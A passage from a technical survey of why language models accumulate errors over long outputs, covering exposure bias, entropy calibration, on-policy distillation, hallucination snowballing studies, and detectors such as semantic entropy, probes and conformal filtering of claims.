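The bound grows with the square root of the length because the excess loss can add up to as much as εT over a document. With ε = 0.0001, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 tokens, the bound allows a gap of 4.8 per token. A near-perfect score on single tokens therefore guarantees very little about a long text. Braverman and colleagues show that no better bound holds in the worst case.

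They then measured the gap in models of the time. On human text, GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words at each step. On its own text, that number rose to 61.2. It also rose for three other models, with the smallest increase being from 28.1 to 34.7.

Making models larger has not solved the problem for prose. Cao and colleagues, whose measurements of rising entropy were discussed earlier, also estimated how fast the gap shrinks as models grow. The gap was proportional to model size raised to a power of about −0.05 for Wikipedia articles and stories, and about −0.3 for computer code, so a model ten times larger has a gap about 11% smaller for prose and 50% smaller for code. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponents were about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, which means the gap shrank faster with size than it did for Llama 2 and Pythia.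 Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer models benefited from less varied, higher-quality data late in pretraining.

Their explanation for the difference between prose and code uses the same count of singletons that predicts invented birthdays. In a simplified model, generation goes well until the program produces an item that appeared only once in training, and then it derails. The chance of derailing at each step is therefore the singleton rate. If the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, this rate shrinks with the number m of training examples as m^(1/α − 1).

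For code, α was about 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33. For the two kinds of prose, it was 0.92 and 1.11, which predicts exponents close to zero. Prose has so many rare items that new ones keep appearing as the data grow. The predictions are close to the measurements, but there are only three datasets.

### Lower entropy and what it costs

If large base models drift, we need to explain how chat models write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss on human text, as lowering the temperature does. Truncating unlikely tokens has a similar effect. Tuning pushed the largest models past calibration into overconfidence, with entropy below their log loss. Tuned models stay coherent because their text is less varied than human writing.

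In principle, a model can avoid this tradeoff. Braverman and colleagues prove that the power distribution, which sharpens the probabilities of whole strings but is infeasible to compute exactly, can match entropy to log loss without raising the log loss. Cao and colleagues describe a procedure that would run in a feasible number of steps if a network could learn to predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. They call it impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

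Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, offer a usable approximation. Their method, EPIC, gives each candidate token v a weight of

q(v) × exp(−α × H(v)),

where q(v) is its original probability, H(v) is the expected entropy of the next few tokens after it, and α is fitted to real text. To save computation, EPIC estimates H(v) only for tokens with a realistic chance of winning. Ahmed and Singh report that language models acting as judges preferred its stories to those from standard truncation methods, that its summaries were more faithful to their sources, and that it did better on mathematics problems.

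Even so, rising entropy measures drift rather than falsehood. If a base model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for a person it has never seen, its entropy at that point is 5.9 nats, and its average log loss on the true date is also 5.9. The model is therefore perfectly entropy-calibrated at that point, even though the date it generates is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Lowering entropy can even make a false claim more likely. In the earlier example of a bridge's opening date, "In" is followed by one of three equally likely years, so the entropy after it is 1.10. "During" is usually followed by "wartime", and the entropy after it is only 0.33. With α = 1, the formula cuts the probability of "In" from 0.60 to 0.41 because its continuation is more uncertain. The probability of claiming that the bridge opened in wartime rises from 0.36 to 0.53, although the model's original probabilities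 favoured peacetime.

### Training on the model's own text

One direct way to address exposure bias is to train the model on contexts it produced. Scheduled sampling does this by sometimes replacing a human-written token in the context with one the model generated. The target is still the next token of the original text.

Because the target doesn't change, a procedure meant to prevent errors can teach the model to ignore what it has just written. In the hypothetical world where every text is either "Paris, France" or "Rome, Italy", suppose the original is "Paris, France" and the model's own token, "Rome", replaces "Paris". The target is still "France", so training rewards "Rome, France". If half of the cities in the contexts are the model's own random choices, log loss is lowest when the model writes "Italy" after "Rome" only 75% of the time, so a quarter of its sentences would be false.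 If all the cities are its own choices, half of its sentences would be false.

A better target requires knowing what should come next in the altered text. DAgger, an imitation-learning method published in 2011, lets the learner act and has an expert label each situation it reaches with the right action. In some tasks, these labels require no extra work. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search system this way on questions that need several documents, because the known set of relevant documents gives the right next step even after a wrong one.

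For general text, developers can use a stronger model as the expert. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes an answer, and the larger teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position. After the student writes "Rome", the teacher gives "Italy" a high probability. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) notes that this gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning, which also trains on the model's own output, depends on rewards.

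Some direct evidence of the mismatch comes from distillation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a student on fixed answers and added up its divergence from the teacher along each text. The total grew faster when the student continued its own text than when it continued the fixed answer, and the gap widened with length. According to *CV-OPD* (2026), earlier experiments showed that on-policy distillation can reduce the mismatch.

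But *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that the teacher has an exposure problem too, which it calls reversed exposure bias. The paper used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a student with 4 billion parameters. As the student's texts got longer, the teachers' predictions on them moved further from their predictions on teacher-written text. The teacher's guidance may therefore be least reliable late in a long answer that has gone wrong, where it would help the student most.

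One way around this is to let the teacher see the correct answer, but *CV-OPD* cites evidence that the answer can then leak into the student's training or encourage shortcuts in its reasoning. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) avoids student-written text, which also saves the computation needed to generate new text during training. It mixes two kinds of target, the teacher's chosen tokens and the teacher's full probabilities.

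The theory gives mixed support to on-policy training. Foster and colleagues prove that when the true distribution is among the candidate distributions, learning from an expert's corrections cannot in general beat training with ordinary log loss without further assumptions. When it is not, the barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues found also applies to the token-based objectives of on-policy imitation learning.

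DAgger's theoretical advantage is clearest when a mistake is easy to repair. Its guarantee scales with how much damage a single wrong step does if the expert takes over afterward. For a car near the edge of the road, the damage is small because the expert steers back. For a language model that has written a false date, the damage depends on the teacher. A teacher that continues the biography smoothly leaves the error in place, while one that gives a high probability to a correction can teach the model to retract it.

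## How one false claim leads to others

Snowballing means that an early false claim makes later false claims in the same text more likely. When researchers planted errors in GPT-4o's biographies, the errors had little effect on the accuracy of later claims, but other experiments have found much larger effects.

### Why a wrong answer attracts support

People who write that a number is not prime have usually found a factor first, so in human text a factor tends to follow. A model that has learned this pattern puts a high probability on naming a factor after it writes "No, 9677 is not prime", even if the "No" was a guess. But 9677 is prime, so the claim about the factor is false too. The model is much less likely to retract the "No", because writers seldom publish a mistake and its correction side by side.

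*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the general problem as a delusion, in which a program mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. Suppose two women share a name and a user asks about one of them. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to the lawyer from Leeds and 0.3 to the chemist from York. If the model then samples "York", the probability of "chemist" rises to one, because a human writer who put "York" would have meant the chemist. But the model drew "York" at random, so the word is not evidence of whom the user meant.

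The paper's remedy is to treat generated words as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden facts behind human text. The model would then keep the probability of "lawyer" at 0.7 after "York", and would often describe a nonexistent lawyer from York.

In this example, conditioning on "York" makes errors occur together but doesn't increase their average number. If the probabilities are calibrated, sampling picks the wrong woman 42% of the time and gets both details wrong in those cases, for an average of 0.84 errors per answer. Drawing the two details independently gives the same average. An early error increases the total only if the model would otherwise have done better on the later claims.

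### Fluent translations of something else

Researchers first linked such errors to exposure bias in studies of machine translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on medical text, computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a German line telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines." The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical text and 33–35% on the other material.

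Researchers compared the probabilities a translation model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a translation that began wrongly lost almost no further ground to the correct one. This also helps explain why wide beams do harm. In one model, the share of hallucinations rose from 27% with a beam of one to 39% with a beam of 50, since a wide beam keeps more candidate translations that begin badly.

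Wang and Sennrich then used minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations and is trained to favour those closest to a human translation. This cut the hallucination rate from 33% to 26% in one model and from 35% to 29% in another. If the method removed exposure bias completely, about four fifths of the hallucinations had other causes. Exposure bias may not have caused all of the remaining fifth either, because the method also changes what training rewards.

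### Errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false claims that a model could recognise as false in another setting. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- **Prime numbers.** Each question asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes.
- **Senators.** Each asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no.
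- **Flights.** Each listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether one city could be reached from another, and the answer was always no.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a network should be unable to work out in the single step before its first token. ChatGPT still began with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 96% of the time. On average, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and both always went on to justify their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 supported its claim that 9677 is not prime by writing that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685.

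The researchers then asked the same model about each justification in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Unlike the errors in the example of the two women, the errors identified here resulted from the first wrong answer. A user can run the same check by pasting a doubtful claim into a new conversation.

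The evidence is weakest for prime numbers. No proposed factor of a prime can be right, so a model that answered "No" to every question about factors would appear to recognise all its errors. The results for the senator and flight questions are more convincing, because the models wrongly answered "Yes" and then rejected the details they had given in support.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer reduced GPT-4's error rate to 4% and ChatGPT's to 9%. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors included a claim it rejected when asked separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

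Zhang and colleagues designed their questions to force a premature answer, so the high error rates are weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary questions. Both models are also long out of date. The experiment still shows that a model can generate a false claim that it would reject in another context, so not every false claim reflects missing knowledge.

### Planting errors in a running sum

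In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that requires no outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

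A wrong total carries over into every later one, so Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately. If the previous total was wrongly given as 40 and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as correct. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next update was, an effect they call self-conditioning.

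When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history reduced these models' accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of wrong answers, much as it picks up the right pattern from worked examples in a prompt. Showing models only the most recent turns helped, though this works only in tasks where older turns don't matter.

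*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that call software tools and found that a failed call in the transcript made the model more likely to issue the same call again. A second failure raised that probability by a further factor of about 28 (3.33 nats). Error messages that repeated the failed call roughly doubled the probability that the model would repeat it.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and count its records. The count was never wrong in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers, and the model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

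This is only a partial replication because the instructions required the model to build on its previous count. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, each later step was a correct addition to a wrong number. The experiment shows that one false value can persist, but not that it makes new mistakes more likely. Serval also found that errors in recognising repeated records increased late in the task even when the history contained no errors. That result rests on only five late errors on each of two machines, but it suggests that self-conditioning isn't the only cause of decline.

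### Reasoning before the answer

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models did not self-condition in thinking mode, which adds a chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their previous answers in their new reasoning.

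Reasoning protects a model less when it has to examine a wrong solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at mathematics, science, coding and puzzle questions and told them to check each attempt before solving the problem themselves. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, one wrong attempt reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 51% to 18%. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%. The study sampled 16 answers per question, but each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, so the drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too small to be sure of.

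In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues found that solutions the models wrote after seeing a failed attempt were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it, so the models were not just copying the wrong answer. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Even in the runs where gpt-oss-20b itself correctly labeled the attempt wrong, it did much worse than with no attempt, while Nemotron models largely recovered.

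This matters for systems that ask a model to revise its own work. When gpt-oss-20b revised its answers, its accuracy fell with each round, whereas voting among independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

### Long factual answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied claims about the world in long answers from 11 Qwen3, OLMo and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered without a thinking step. A version of Claude split each answer into single claims and checked them, mostly by searching the web. Chakrabarti then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share rose by the end, as a proportion of the starting share.

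The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last column is the product of the previous two, and is approximate because those two come from different statistical fits.

| Model size | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
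| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

As the models grow, their first claims become more accurate, but the relative rise in unsupported claims gets larger, except at 14B. The largest model has the lowest share of unsupported claims at both the start and the end (last column), which is evidence against Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. In percentage points, the rise is about 9 for the smallest model, peaks at 23 for the 4B model, and is 17 for the largest.

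Measuring degradation as a relative increase makes it look smaller in models that start badly. On biographies, about 90% of the 1.7B model's first claims were unsupported, so the share could rise by at most 11% in relative terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, compares that model's 5.8% rise with a 230% rise for the 32B model. Odds have no such ceiling, and on LongFact++ the odds that a claim was unsupported rose over an answer by a factor of 1.5 in the smallest model, 2.7 at 4B and 3.1 at 32B. Degradation therefore does increase with model size, but mostly among the small models.

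Chakrabarti also measured how often an unsupported claim followed another. The relative risk is the chance that a claim is unsupported when the previous one was, divided by the chance when the previous one was supported. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, it rose from 1.08 in the 0.6B model to 1.71 in the 8B model. Much of this rise again comes from a smaller denominator. The chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim, and from 80% to 50% after an unsupported one. The gap between these chances was 6 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 in the other three.

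### When the topic itself is unknown

False claims could also cluster because the model knows little about the topic. An answer about an obscure chemist may contain ten unrelated errors. Chakrabarti controls for this mainly by including only mixed answers, which excludes topics where the model got everything right or everything wrong. Without that restriction, the relative risk in the 8B model is 2.85 instead of 1.71, so differences between topics account for much of the raw figure.

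Differences between topics could account for the rest too. Suppose that half of a model's answers are on familiar topics, where 10% of claims are false, and half are on obscure ones, where 50% are false. Suppose also that no claim affects any other. If the answers are long, nearly all of them contain both true and false claims. A false claim is followed by another 43% of the time, and a true claim by a false one 24% of the time. The relative risk is 1.8 without any snowballing, slightly above Chakrabarti's highest figure.

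Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter control in their study of GPT-4o's biographies, comparing each claim with the average error rate of its own biography. They found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring errors. This is roughly the difference between the chance of an error after a false claim and the chance after a true one, so it can be compared with 0.21 for Chakrabarti's 8B model. They call the effect weak, but with about 9% of claims false, a claim is false about 18% of the time after an error and about 8% of the time after a true claim, a relative risk of 2.2. When errors are rare, a small absolute effect can look large as a ratio.

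Even that correlation could arise because neighbouring sentences cover the same little-known part of someone's life. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on their early or personal life. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate when the first section grew from about 100 words to more than 400, although a longer first section would normally contain more errors.

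Chakrabarti also tried to show causation by intervening while a model was writing. A larger model, usually from the same family, calculated its own probability for each possible next token x. The gap between the two models is

δ(x) = ln p_small(x) − ln p_large(x).

Whenever the smaller model gave far too little probability to the larger model's preferred token, the procedure adjusted the smaller model's distribution for two tokens. The adjustment reduced the variance of δ, by half in the best settings, but kept its average the same so that the larger model would not simply supply the answer. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text fell by 35–74% across six models, including a drop from 35% to 13% in Qwen3-8B. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the distribution in just any way would not have produced the benefit.

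These figures are probably too favourable, because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. The method is also impractical, since anyone running the larger model could ask it the question directly. The procedure intervened at many points in each answer, so it may have prevented new errors as well as ones that followed from earlier errors.

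In a second version, Chakrabarti intervened only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21–60% of the second ones. This is closer to a test of snowballing, but it included only cases where the second claim had originally turned out unsupported. In mixed answers from Qwen3-8B, only half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are also unsupported, so rewriting the second claim from scratch could remove about half of these errors by chance. The intervention removed 33–39% of them in that model. It was not a completely fresh attempt because it reused the original random draws, but without a neutral change for comparison, it is unclear how many of the second claims would have come out true anyway.

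Planted errors are better evidence because the researcher chooses where the error goes, regardless of the topic. They did clear harm in the running sums and the competition problems, but very little in the biographies. The harm probably depends on how much the later text relies on the error, as a justification relies on the answer it supports.

### Larger and newer models

It is risky to extend Chakrabarti's results to today's leading systems. The relative risks in mixed answers were measured only in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and every model answered without reasoning first. The gap between the two chances barely changed from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that size alone will not prevent self-conditioning but that reasoning may. That benefit may not extend to factual recall, because a model can recompute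 a sum from the numbers in its context but cannot reason its way to a birthday it never learned.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, provide some evidence from stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with thinking. Their 950 conversations covered law, research, medicine and coding, and another model wrote the follow-up questions. Outside coding, they counted a claim as a hallucination if the source it cited did not exist or did not support it. Even with web search, the best model's rate was about 30%. Thinking reduced hallucinations, but the rate rose in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to earlier errors carrying forward.

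Follow-up questions may also ask for more specialised details, which would raise the error rate even if earlier errors had no effect on later ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting a false claim in the first turn of some conversations, as Zhao and colleagues did in their biographies, and then asking the same follow-up questions in all of them.

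## Measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words

Studies of snowballing usually check each claim against Wikipedia or a web search. A user often has nothing to check against, but can ask the model the same question several times. If one answer gives Vienna as the place where a treaty was signed and the next gives Prague, at least one of them is wrong. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, so differences in wording alone do not count as uncertainty.

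### From sampled answers to one number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c).
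4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

A second language model checks for entailment between answers. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because a one-word answer like "Paris" makes a claim only when read with its question, such as one about the capital of France. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

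Suppose ten answers about the treaty are all worded differently and equally probable. Five name Vienna, three Prague and two Berlin. The entropy over strings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03.

If all ten answers name Vienna in different words, the string entropy is still 2.30, but the semantic entropy is 0. String entropy is always the sum of semantic entropy and the average entropy of the wording within each group. Wording accounts for all 2.30 in the unanimous answers but only 1.27 in the split ones, where meaning accounts for the other 1.03.

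Semantic entropy also differs from semantic confidence, which is the share of the most common answer. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, its semantic entropy is 0.67. If the other 40% is split evenly among four answers, the semantic entropy rises to 1.23, but the semantic confidence stays at 60%. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so researchers mostly use it to rank answers from most to least doubtful.

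### The original tests

The standard score for such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and drew ten answers per question. With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Simply counting the groups scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers to a question had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

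The method became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used it to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which differs by one letter.

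They tested LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, withholding supporting passages so that the models would make enough mistakes. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-adjusted string entropy. Semantic entropy did about equally well for small and large models.

The two papers estimate the entropy differently. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages −ln p(c) over the groups, counting each once. In their own example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" have a total probability of 0.9 and "London" has 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.33. The averaging formula gives 1.20 because it weights London as heavily as Paris. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. Their discrete version replaces p(c) with the group's share of the samples. It performed about as well and works with commercial models that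 don't provide token probabilities.

### Later comparisons

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed and depend heavily on the settings. Lamb and colleagues retested the discrete version on Qwen2.5 7B. At a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used, it scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on Natural Questions and 0.59 on SQuAD. At 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues used, the scores rose to 0.83, 0.75 and 0.65, and a temperature fitted to each dataset raised them to 0.85, 0.76 and 0.71. Some of the differences between published scores may therefore come from the sampling temperature.

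*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.70 and 0.84 for three model families on four sets of questions, before the models received the paper's own training. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.77 for Llama 3.2 1B on one dataset and 0.54, with a margin of error of about 0.04, on another. The method usually does much better than guessing, but at a score of 0.75, a wrong answer still looks more certain than a right one a quarter of the time.

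A more serious objection concerns how researchers decide which answers are right. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Portugal" and the model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal". Only one of the seven words matches, so the usual form of ROUGE-L gives 0.25 and the true answer is marked wrong. A detector that only flags long answers would then seem good at catching false ones.

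*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two ways of judging whether answers were correct, ROUGE and a language model, and found that ROUGE had inflated the scores of many detectors. It also found that the mean and spread of answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length, even if length isn't a sensible measure of doubt.

### Cheaper and finer variants

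Most of the computing time for semantic entropy goes into generating the extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) drew 100 answers per prompt, which took more than a week on one high-end graphics processor, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. Ten samples seem to be enough for ranking. Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, and the AUROC of their confidence measures hardly changed.

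Small samples distort estimates of semantic entropy. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35% of cases, and the estimate will be zero. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays has a semantic entropy of 5.90, but an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. *SENECA* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of meanings that have not appeared in the samples.

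The alternative that takes the least computation uses the likelihood of a single answer, so it needs no extra samples. *LProp* (2026) describes the basic version, which adds up the log losses of the answer's tokens. But this brings back the problem that semantic entropy was meant to solve. In the treaty example, every string has a probability of 0.1, so each answer scores 2.30 whether or not the other nine mean the same thing.

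Another way to reduce sampling is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a probe can learn to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the network. The probe needs no human labels, because the sampled answers supply the training target. But it learns to recognise disagreement among answers rather than error, so it should miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses.

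A probe can instead learn from answers marked right or wrong. It can then detect errors that all the samples share, but someone has to mark the answers, and what the probe learns may not carry over to new subjects. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a simple probe of this kind averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions differed from the test questions.

Developers can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true" as the score. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first saw its other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples, so the method still required samples and some marked answers. It averaged 0.698, but it seemed to improve with model size and may do better with today's models.

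Other variants still sample several answers but measure how similar they are instead of sorting them into separate groups by meaning. Kernel language entropy, one of the methods compared in *SENECA*, uses a table of the similarity between each pair of answers. It divides every entry by the number of answers so that the table's eigenvalues sum to one, then calculates the entropy of those eigenvalues. If every pair is either identical in meaning (1) or unrelated (0), the nonzero eigenvalues are the fractions of answers in each group, and the result is ordinary semantic entropy.

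Suppose five answers give the start of a television service as 1998 and five give it as 1 October 1998. If the two kinds of answer are put in separate groups, the entropy is 0.69. If they instead have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. However, someone has to choose the scale of similarity, and a scale that treats a missing day as a minor difference may do the same for a wrong letter in KRAS G12D.

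### Splitting a long answer into claims

Grouping whole biographies by meaning would put nearly every one in its own group. Regenerating one sentence at a time also fails because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. That difference shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

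To check a generated biography, a language model splits it into single claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. For the claim that a woman was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was she born?" The model that wrote the biography then answers each question three times without seeing the text. The software calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, and averages the result over the questions for that claim.

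With four answers, the entropy can take only five values: 0 if all agree, 0.56 for a 3–1 split, 0.69 for 2–2, 1.04 for 2–1–1 and 1.39 if all differ. Even this coarse score beat two ways of asking the model to check its own claims. The test was small, covering 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people. The researchers chose people who had a Wikipedia page but little else written about them online.

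### Dropping claims to reach a stated error rate

Scoring each claim makes it possible to delete the doubtful ones, but someone still has to choose the threshold for deletion. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that guarantees a given error rate. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to the claims in language-model answers.

The developer first collects n answers and has people mark every claim as true or false. Each claim has a confidence score, for example the share of newly generated answers that support it. Let tᵢ be the highest score of any false claim in answer i. Deleting every claim with a score of tᵢ or less would leave only true ones. If an answer has true claims at 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 and a false one at 0.6, then tᵢ is 0.6, and the true claim at 0.4 is deleted too.

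The developer then sorts the values of tᵢ from lowest to highest. To ensure that at most a share α of new answers keep a false claim, the threshold is the value at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 marked answers and α = 10%, that is the 90th value. From then on, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99 marked ones, its t is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, in which case every false claim in the new answer is deleted. This guarantee covers the whole answer, so it is much stronger than 90% accuracy per claim.

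The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores mean deleting more true claims. An empty answer also satisfies it, since it contains nothing false. The 90% is an average over all answers of the same kind, so the error rate could be far above 10% for obscure people and far below it for famous ones. The guarantee doesn't cover questions about a different subject.

Repeated errors can make the method useless. If at least 10 of the 99 marked answers contain a false claim that every fresh sample supports, those claims get the highest possible score. The 90th value is then also the highest possible score, so the software deletes everything.

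### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects inconsistency. If a model gives the same answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar acknowledged this when the *Nature* paper came out, telling the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, so it matters how common those errors are. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore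 make fewer errors, but semantic entropy misses a larger share of them.

They then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using two question sets, TriviaQA and the science set SciQ. They trained the probes on labeled answers from one set and tested them on the other. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
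|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on self-consistent errors largely because of how the test defines them. These errors all have zero entropy, so no right answer can have less. If 90% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, counting each tie as half. Scores slightly above 0.5 are possible only because drawing or grouping the samples again can give a different result.

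The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require those detectors to fail. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, though the probes still did much better than guessing. The best results came from adding a probe that reads a second model's activations as it processes the answer. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

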